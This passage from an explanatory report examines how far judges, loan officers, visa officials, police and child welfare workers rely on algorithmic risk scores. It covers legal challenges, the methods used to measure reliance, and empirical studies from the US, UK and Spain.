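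The campaigners also cited a 2017 inspection report as saying that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes that report as a warning that this might happen, and Bolt records that the visa service strongly rejected the concern. The 2017 report is therefore weaker evidence of reliance on the tool than the campaigners suggested.

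Their argument about feedback was better. Visa refusals counted among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on the suspect list. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally reliable, and officers would refuse 10% of each group under the same checks. If closer scrutiny of one country's applicants raises their refusal rate to 15%, the extra refusals help keep that country on the list, and the tool's ratings are then based partly on refusals that those ratings caused.

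The Home Office withdrew the tool before a court ruled on any of this, while denying that it was discriminatory, so the case produced no judgment on how far a rating may influence an officer. EIN, an immigration law website, quotes campaigners who called the case the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system.

The first replacement sorted applications by four facts about the applicant, such as recent travel and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their annual income. But in October 2021 the Home Office again allowed closer checks on listed nationalities, under a new ministerial authorisation. Neal, Bolt's successor, found 41 risk profiles that sent matching applications to more senior officers as "complex". One covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain centre, because about 6% of matching applicants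 had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94% could face a longer wait for matching the profile. Neal concluded that officers were, overall, deciding applications on their merits and that the system appeared to comply with equality law. However, ten of the 45 equality assessments behind the profiles were overdue for review.

### What each claimant had to prove

The right a claimant invokes determines how much they have to prove about reliance on a score. Loomis's fair trial claim required him to show how the judge had used his scores, and the best evidence was the judge's own account. NJCM's private life claim concerned the legislation behind SyRI, so the group did not need to show that anyone had lost a benefit because of a risk report.

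Under equality law, less favourable treatment because of nationality can be unlawful even if the applicant eventually gets the visa. JCWI's claim would therefore not have depended on whether the rating affected the decision, but it did because a minister had authorised the closer scrutiny. Equality law also leaves out many people whom a score can harm. For example, someone rated badly only because of a low income has no race discrimination claim unless using income puts people of a particular race or nationality at an unjustified disadvantage.

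The private life claim is the easiest to prove, but a win there may not last, because the government could pass a new law that uses the same kind of score with more openness and better safeguards. If Loomis had won, he would have received a new sentencing hearing, a more direct remedy for someone facing prison.

### What judges and officials are told to do

The rules for American judges differ by state. Wisconsin judges must read the warnings and give independent reasons. Indiana's highest court also set a limit in 2010, when it held that scores may shape how someone serves a sentence but are not meant to determine its length. According to the survey of state laws in the Loomis judgment, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessment results, so a judge there could not ignore a tool they distrusted.

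The EU's AI Act has prohibited some crime predictions since February 2025. When authorities use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence, the assessment may not be "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. They may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A court or regulator would still have to determine whether the official had such facts and used them, which is difficult for the same reasons as in Loomis's case.

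British visa officials had more detailed instructions when Neal inspected them in January 2023. Risk profiles could distinguish only between nationalities on the authorised list, and each profile needed its own equality assessment. Staff were supposed to review the profiles every month with immigration enforcement and remove those that were no longer accurate. These rules govern who receives closer scrutiny, but they don't limit how much an officer may infer from the label "complex".

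Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff that it expected them to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools do not capture. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited this figure and said it expected judges to exercise discretion too, but it did not say how often they should depart from a score.

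## How can reliance be measured?

Wisconsin's corrections department expects 10% disagreement from its staff, which is an agreement rate of 90%. An organisation can calculate this rate by comparing the recommendations and final decisions in its records. But the rate is weak evidence of reliance, since a person's decision and a score may agree simply because both are based on the same facts. If Ana had missed 20 payments last year, a loan officer would probably have refused her with or without a score. To measure reliance, someone has to find out what the officer would have done if the score had been different or missing.

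### Agreement with and without the score

Suppose a score marks 200 of 1,000 applicants for refusal. Loan officers who see the score refuse 190 of those 200 and 20 of the other 800. Without the score, the same officers would have refused 150 of the 200 and 40 of the 800.

| Applicants | Refused with the score | Refused without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 marked for refusal | 190 | 150 | 40 more |
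| 800 others | 20 | 40 | 20 fewer |
| All 1,000 | 210 | 190 | 20 more |
| Agreement with the score | 97% | 91% | 6 points |

The officers would have agreed with the score 91% of the time without seeing it. The score changed at least 60 outcomes, adding at least 40 refusals and preventing at least 20. These are minimums because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If five of the 200 got a loan only because their scores were less bad than the officer had feared, the score must have added 45 refusals to produce the same total. On these figures, the score could have changed as many as 120 outcomes. The overall refusal rate is even less informative than the agreement rate, since it rises only from 19% to 21%.

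Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation when it differs from their own judgement. When the two match, their measure has no value. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, call a similar probability responsiveness. In their model it fits together with the agreement rate as follows:

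agreement with the score = agreement without it + (1 − agreement without it) × responsiveness

Without seeing the score, the officers would have disagreed with it in 90 cases. If the score only ever moved them towards its recommendation, they switched to agreeing with it in 60 of those 90. Their responsiveness is therefore 67%, and 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.67 gives the 97% agreement rate. A second lender relies on the score much more, although its officers agree with it less often. They agree in 90% of cases but would have agreed in only 60% without seeing it. Their responsiveness is 75%, and the score changed 300 outcomes per 1,000, compared with 60 at the first lender.

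*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in an experiment in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge tended to set harsher bail terms for people with higher risk scores even when the judge had not seen the scores.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

One way to learn what an officer would have done is to ask for a judgement, show the score, and ask again. When the judgement is a number, psychologists summarise the change as the weight of advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

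weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 40% chance that Ana will miss payments. The agency's estimate is 70%, and after seeing it the officer settles on 60%. The officer has moved 20 of the 30 points towards the agency's estimate, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely.

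The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It can also give extreme weights when the two are close. An officer who starts at 40%, receives advice of 41% and ends at 45% gets a weight of 5. Researchers clean their data in different ways. *Belief Revision and Delusions* left out the 2.33% of answers that matched the advice from the start, while *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* counted every weight above 1 as 1. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) kept only cases with a gap of at least five units. These are reasonable choices, but a lender that reports an average weight should state which ones it made.

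An average can also hide how people behave. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who keeps their first estimate 70% of the time and fully adopts the advice the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, although they never blend the two. At a bank, the score alone would then set the estimate for three applicants in ten and have no influence on the other seven. A chart of all the weights would show this pattern.

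The weight of advice measures the change in the officer's estimate, which may or may not change the outcome. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 50%, Ana loses the loan because her estimate moved from 40% to 60%. Another applicant's estimate might move from 20% to 40% after advice of 50%. The weight is again 0.67, but he gets the loan with or without the advice.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often use the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of decisions people switched to match the system by the number of initial disagreements. In the example with 1,000 applicants, that gives 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which would be 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. To interpret a switch fraction, readers need to know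 which denominator the lender used.

All these measures assume that the first judgement is independent of the score, which becomes doubtful once people have used a tool for a while. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice learned to imitate its past predictions, even in the estimates they gave before seeing the next one. An experienced loan officer may likewise refuse Ana before seeing her score, because her file resembles others that scored badly. Seeing the score would then change nothing, and the switch fraction would fall even as the scoring system's influence grew.

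### Hiding the score at random

An organisation can measure reliance without asking for two judgements by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases. In Dane County, staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. It scores the chance that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history only if the case number was even. The first analysis covered 1,891 cases.

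The design rests on two assumptions when researchers use it to measure reliance:

- The two groups are alike except for the printout. Court staff assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number came next, so they had no way to steer a case into either group.
- Showing the score in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. Statisticians call this no interference.

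Imai and colleagues also assumed that the printout could affect an arrested person's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. They needed this assumption to study whether the decisions improved, but not to measure how much they changed.

Raji and Liu doubt the second assumption. A judge who sees scores in only half of all cases may ignore them to treat everyone consistently, or may learn what high-risk people look like and apply that knowledge when the score is hidden. Either habit would make the two groups' decisions more similar, so the trial would understate reliance. In one of their models, a judge starts to follow scores only after seeing them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows half the scores will find no reliance, yet the judge would follow every score once the court showed them in all cases. Raji and Liu simulated these effects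 using the Dane County data, so they have shown that the problem is possible, not that it occurred there. An organisation with many officers could reduce the problem by randomly varying the share of scores that each officer sees.

A trial that compared only overall refusal rates would have found a difference of two percentage points among the 1,000 applicants and missed the 60 changed outcomes. To find them, the lender must also calculate the hidden scores and compare the groups separately for each recommendation. Even then, the trial compares a score with no score, while reliance as defined for Ana compares a score of 61 with a score of 75. The same question of baseline arose in Loomis's case. Measuring the effect of a different score directly would require showing officers false scores for real applicants, which a bank or court could hardly justify.

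### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Researchers can use a cut-off as a substitute for a trial. If the bank's cut-off is 65, applicants who score 64 and 65 are nearly identical as borrowers, but the bank's guidelines recommend refusing only those at 64. Suppose officers refuse 80% of those at 64 and 30% of those at 65. Most of the 50-percentage-point gap must then come from the recommendation. In practice, researchers use a regression discontinuity design, in which they take a wider range of scores, fit a line on each side of the cut-off and measure the jump between the lines at the cut-off.

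In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied sentencing in Virginia by comparing nonviolent offenders just below and just above a cut-off. Those below it received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. The comparison depends on the two groups being very similar in everything except their classification, which may not be true if whoever fills in the form adjusts the answers to get the result they want. Stevenson and Doleac therefore checked whether scores bunched on one side of the cut-off and whether age, race or criminal history changed suddenly there. They found no sign of manipulation, but the scores were too unevenly distributed for the bunching test to provide much evidence.

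In lending, staff may manipulate the data behind a score. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank whose software automatically rejected anyone with a rating worse than the cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the data and request a new rating, and they earned bonuses for each loan. One officer entered liabilities of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 for a customer, and the software rejected the application. The officer then changed the figures to €10,000 and €1,950, which was just enough to pass. After such changes, the applicants just above the cut-off include people whom an officer chose to help, so the group no longer resembles the applicants just below it.

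Other things may also change at the cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk predictions and in June 2011 also began to receive recommendations based on them. People just below the high-risk line received a recommendation for lenient bail, but they also had a different risk label from people just above it. Albright compared the jump at the line before and after June 2011 and attributed the change to the new policy. This method assumes that nothing else began to affect the two sides differently at the same time, but the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may have ignored before. Albright treated the first estimate as an upper limit and then adjusted it.

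Reliance is also harder to measure when people are scored repeatedly. Hospitals recalculate some patients' risk scores throughout their stay and alert staff when a score crosses a threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) warns that using each patient's highest score can mislead, because treatment after the first alert may affect later scores. The same problem could arise at a bank that rescores its customers every month, if cutting a customer's credit limit changes her next score.

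Even a well-conducted study of this kind provides little evidence about people whose scores are far from the cut-off. It would also miss an officer who counts each lost point slightly against the applicant. That officer's refusals rise steadily as scores fall, with no jump at 65, although many applicants would get a different decision if their scores were much higher. A jump is good evidence that officers rely on the cut-off, but finding no jump doesn't prove that they ignore the score.

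### Learning from faulty scores

A technical fault can create a comparison that a bank could not ethically arrange. Suppose 200 applicants should all have scored 75, but a fault shows 100 of them as 61. If the bank lends to 90 of the applicants with the correct score and 55 of those with the wrong one, about 35 people lost a loan because of the fault. This comparison closely matches the definition of reliance because only the displayed score differs between the groups.

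*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault in a child welfare hotline's scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study workers' reliance on its scores. Hotline workers see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Among cases with the same displayed score, the share that workers investigated varied with the correct score, so workers were not simply following the score on the screen.

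The design assumes that the cases affected by the fault were otherwise similar to the unaffected ones. This is uncertain in Allegheny County, because the fault replaced recorded information with false zeros, so families with longer records were more exposed to it. Comparing cases with the same correct score reduces this problem but does not remove it. The design also assumes that workers should have seen the recalculated score. Some recalculated scores differed from the originals only because the facts changed later, for instance when staff identified a different person as the suspected perpetrator. In those cases, the original score was not a mistake.

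Workers must also be unaware of the fault, or they may distrust every score while it lasts. The workers in Allegheny County could still see the correct records in another system, so the study measures reliance on a wrong score when better information is close at hand. A loan officer who receives only Ana's score could not correct it this way. Researchers can't plan such studies, but the one in Allegheny County is not the only example. Albright cites earlier work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used calculation mistakes in sentencing recommendations.

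### Appropriate reliance

A lender can't tell whether its officers should rely on a score less just from how much they rely on it, because following a correct score can save an applicant from an officer's mistake. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

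The simplest measures are the share of wrong recommendations that people follow and the share of correct ones that they reject. But these measures count an officer as over-relying on the score even if the officer would have made the same mistake without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used these older measures. Another ten counted only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results. The table applies them to the 90 disagreements from the example, assuming that the score was right in 50.

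| First decision | Score | Final decision | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the score | Correct AI reliance | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the score | Over-reliance | 20 |

Two ratios summarise these results:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%
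- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

An officer who always follows the score gets 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second, so neither means much alone. The officers in the example ended up right in 60 of the 90 cases, compared with 50 if they had always followed the score and 40 if they had always ignored it. Their review helped, although they still followed the score in half of the cases where it was wrong.

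Guo and colleagues think such counts mix up two problems. Officers may follow the score too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first problem reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, which is unrelated to discrimination in law. To separate the two, they compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Telling officers how accurate the score is might correct how often they follow it, but they may need more time or better evidence about each applicant to choose the right cases. Guo and colleagues also measure mistakes by how much damage they do, because following a score too often does little damage if the officer's own judgement would have been about as good.

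For estimates on a scale, the appropriate weight of advice also depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the decision-maker. It is about 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, according to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, and should rise as the adviser becomes more accurate than the decision-maker.

The hardest part outside a laboratory is knowing which advice was correct. If the bank refuses Ana, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid the loan. Courts have the same problem, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Imai and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that their data contained everything the judge knew that also predicted the person's behaviour. This assumption might be false, because lawyers sometimes told the judge about the person's job and family, so the researchers also calculated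 how much their results would change if it was. Estimates of appropriate reliance in real decisions therefore need stronger assumptions than estimates of reliance.

Laboratory studies avoid the problem by using tasks with known answers, but 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay participants. The ratios from these studies may not apply to a loan officer who has handled thousands of files and needs a manager's signature to override a score.

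### The records an organisation needs

An organisation can calculate the agreement rate from the recommendation and the final decision alone. For the other measures, it needs some or all of the following records for each case:

- every score the system produced, with the time, the input data and the model version, including scores that staff later replaced or never saw
- exactly what the decision-maker saw and when, with the score, the risk label and the recommendation recorded separately
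- the cut-off and decision rules in force that day
- the decision-maker's own judgement before seeing the score, at least for a sample of cases
- whether the organisation hid the score, and how it chose the cases
- the other evidence available, such as payslips or notes of a phone call
- the final decision, who made it, and the reasons for any override
- what happened later, such as repayment, a successful complaint or a correction to the data

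Scores are easily lost once they are replaced. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, loan officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications, but the official systems kept only the last rating for each application. In those systems, the customer with €10,000 of liabilities would have appeared to pass at the first attempt. The researchers found the earlier ratings in one risk management system that archived every attempt. Most loan officers did not know about this system, and the bank had rarely used it.

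## How closely do people follow scores?

An official in Catalonia's prison system says staff agree with its risk score at least 95% of the time. Judges in Virginia followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep a low-risk offender out of jail. Both figures measure agreement, which isn't enough to show how much people rely on the score. Researchers who have measured reliance in working systems mostly find that decisions move towards the score, but by less than the designers hoped. Most of this evidence comes from American courts, and there is much less on loan officers.

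People can rely on scores too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide automation bias, the tendency to rely on them too much, into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A loan officer who refuses Ana over a false score, with her payslips on the desk, makes an error of commission. An officer who overlooks another applicant's obvious debts because the score was good makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

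### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

In July 2002 Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. The lowest-risk quarter were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, though judges were free to ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one, and many of those who did would probably have avoided jail or prison without the score.

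The overall incarceration rate for these offences did not change. Judges sent more high-scoring people to jail and fewer low-scoring ones, but there is no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac reach much the same conclusion and suggest that judges had other aims besides jailing the people most likely to reoffend.

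Judges don't make these decisions alone. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the risk score while they negotiate. A low score may have shortened a sentence because the prosecutor offered a better deal, which the judge then approved. In that case the defendant's sentence still depended on the score, but a rule that covers only how judges use scores would not apply to the prosecutor's offer.

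Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when a June 2011 reform added a recommendation not to require money bail, a payment in exchange for release, from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright found that decisions without money bail rose by 50% for these defendants. This is an upper limit on the recommendation's effect, because the reform also told judges to consider the predictions. Albright estimated that judges had already considered them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the high-risk line.

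Recommendations have a surprisingly large effect on judges who already have the predictions behind them, which Albright explains by blame. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. Albright tested this on people facing only misdemeanour charges who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the label added no information, yet decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. This fits the blame explanation well but doesn't rule out others, such as a wish to comply with official policy.

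The effect on who left jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that pretrial release in Kentucky rose by four percentage points, and that it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. Both findings can be true because many people can pay money bail. A judge who stops requiring it from them is being more lenient, but they would have gone home either way.

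### Were the judges right to override?

When judges often disagree with a tool, they could be correcting its mistakes or adding their own. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to find out which in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice changed from release to detention.

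The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Even a judge with good judgement will see more missed court dates and rearrests than a strict colleague if they release almost everyone. If a judge released 80 of 100 people, the researchers asked whether the 80 people with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested less often than the 80 the judge chose.

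The comparison also needs outcomes for people whom the judges detained. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so lenient judges released the kinds of people that strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used the lenient judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes. This method requires projecting beyond the release rates of even the most lenient judges, but the results were similar under other ways of making the projection.

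By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the usual level. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

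The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

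These judges usually made up their minds from a report before the hearing. Hearings typically lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Someone who spends an hour with a defendant might have better reasons for an override. The study also assumes the judges' only legitimate aim was to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. That is the law for bail in that city, but a sentencing judge has other aims.

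### A randomised trial with a different answer

The Dane County trial shows more directly how much a score changes decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation in each of the trial's two groups. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets someone go home without paying.

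| Recommendation | Agreement when the judge did not see it | Agreement when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All 1,891 cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge would have agreed with the recommendation in most cases without seeing the printout. Without it, the judge would have disagreed in about 30% of cases, and seeing it reduced that by 5.6 percentage points. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, the judge changed the decision to match it in roughly 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. This estimate is rough because there were under 2,000 cases, and the data are consistent with anything from about 6% to 32%. If seeing printouts in some cases also influenced the judge's decisions in cases without one, the estimate is too low.

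Seeing the printout did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge did with or without the printout, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. So the judge in Wisconsin was right to resist the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were wrong to do so.

Both results can be true, because the researchers tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge did, so they tested how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as given, which called for cash bail in more than a third of cases. A tool can rank people well and still use the wrong cut-off. In Ana's case, the agency's score might predict repayment better than the loan officer does, but the bank's cut-off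 of 65 might still turn away too many good borrowers.

Researchers have since run a similar trial in Utah. *Triage Score*, a 2026 paper analysing the trial, draws on everything the judges could read when they decided, including the affidavits that set out the grounds for an arrest. That makes it easier than in the Wisconsin work to tell a judge who ignored the score from one who had a good reason to depart from it.

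### Child welfare workers who saw the wrong score

Workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County also resisted their tool, and their decisions can be judged against the recalculated scores. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, workers still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because the agency could not afford more, but they chose different ones. The investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% for the cases that the tool would rate most serious.

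The most serious scores were labelled "mandatory screen-in", which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated only 66% of these cases. Where the label appeared only because of the fault, they investigated 57%. The nine-point difference suggests that workers noticed something was wrong in some of these cases, though they still investigated most of the families.

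Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest, so the extra suspicion was usually justified. Workers made no such correction for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, so their review did little for families with inflated scores in the middle of the range.

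De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the correct records and the fact that they learned the job before the tool existed. They ask whether people who start work with a score already on the screen would do as well. The study can't settle this because it ends in December 2017, little more than a year after the tool came into use. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and a worker who follows a score of 14 that should have been 13 is misled only slightly.

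### Two Spanish systems with 95% agreement

The highest rates of agreement come from Spain, but the evidence about reliance is weakest there. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their answers, and about a hundred "validators" then decide whether the resulting risk level fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes the official Jordi Camps as saying that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more".

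That figure by itself doesn't show whether the algorithm changed few or many of the validators' decisions, and it comes from an official's remark rather than a study.

The distinction matters because RisCanvi often wrongly predicts that prisoners will reoffend. According to AlgorithmWatch, an outside researcher calculated from official figures published in 2014 that more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were false. Those figures are old, and the Catalan government has changed the tool since 2014. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that it planned another update that year. The distinction also matters because prisoners have little chance of challenging a result, since judges regard the prison administration as the real decision-maker.

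Spain's police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. They keep its automatic score in 95% of cases, according to an outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the auditors had limited data, but officials later gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose report The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

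Eticas concludes from the agreement rate that the system decides which protection each woman gets. That may well be true, but an agreement rate alone can't establish it. Officers can raise a score, and the useful figure for a woman in danger would be how often they raise low ones, which an average over all cases doesn't show.

The Star also reports a judicial review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. These deaths are the strongest reason to worry about VioGén, but they are poor evidence of reliance. Eticas found that negligible ratings alone made up 45% of the total, so many deaths would fall into the two lowest groups even if the tool had some ability to predict risk. It is also unknown how officers would have rated the same women without the tool. Later reports of further harm, from 14% of women rated low-risk and 8% of those rated negligible,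 are better evidence of error. *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that Spain has since changed the programme.

### Bankers and recruiters in an experiment

The closest thing to a controlled test of people like Ana's loan officer is an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 banking and human resources professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so a good choice earned the professional more money.

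A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two advised groups which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade than the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one.

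Advice that people mostly ignore can still do harm. The professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the biased system it became a preference for men, along with discrimination against Italians. A small influence in the same direction in every case can change how a whole group fares, although very few of the people refused could show that the advice decided their own case.

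Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms. They also write that people followed the biased system more often when it shared their preferences, but their data make this doubtful. Someone who prefers German applicants will often agree with a system that also prefers them, even without relying on it. The researchers tested whether personal preferences had more influence with a system than without one, and found no difference.

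It is unclear how far this result applies to a bank. The sums at stake were a few euros, nobody had a manager, and no applicant could lose a car. In interviews afterwards, some participants said that at work they put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness. If a bank expects its staff to follow the score, they could therefore do so at a rate much higher than 55%.

### Who gets the benefit of an override

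Overrides can create inequality even when the score does not. Suppose a tool recommends release without money bail for 800 of 1,000 Black defendants and 800 of 1,000 white defendants. If judges override 15% of those recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, 120 Black defendants and 80 white defendants will have to pay bail to be released.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. This difference between counties would have widened the racial gap even if each judge had treated Black and white defendants alike, because the lenient recommendations had the most effect where fewer Black defendants lived.

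Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

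Judges in Virginia shielded young defendants from some of the risk tool's effect by overriding its recommendations. Being young raises a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A reform that pushed judges to comply would therefore have made the treatment of young people much harsher.

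In Allegheny County, workers seem to have followed the tool about equally for Black and white children, and their response did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. In Dane County, the first analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences, but Imai and colleagues saw signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women, regardless of their risk, and stricter with men rated as risky. They call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from preliminary data.

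People may also fail to judge either their own accuracy or the tool's, and so reproduce its biased predictions. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) cites early laboratory experiments by Green and Chen (2019) for this finding. Such experiments mostly use paid online workers, whose choices do not affect whether anyone is jailed. These studies can show that unequal reliance is possible, but finding out whether it happens in a particular court requires that court's records.

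### Why the findings conflict

The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a careful person could find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. Nobody can look up whether Ana will repay her loan, so a loan officer has nothing to check the score against. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this difference is a clue to which bias will dominate. Their explanation fits the American judges reasonably well but not the Spanish police, who were also making predictions.

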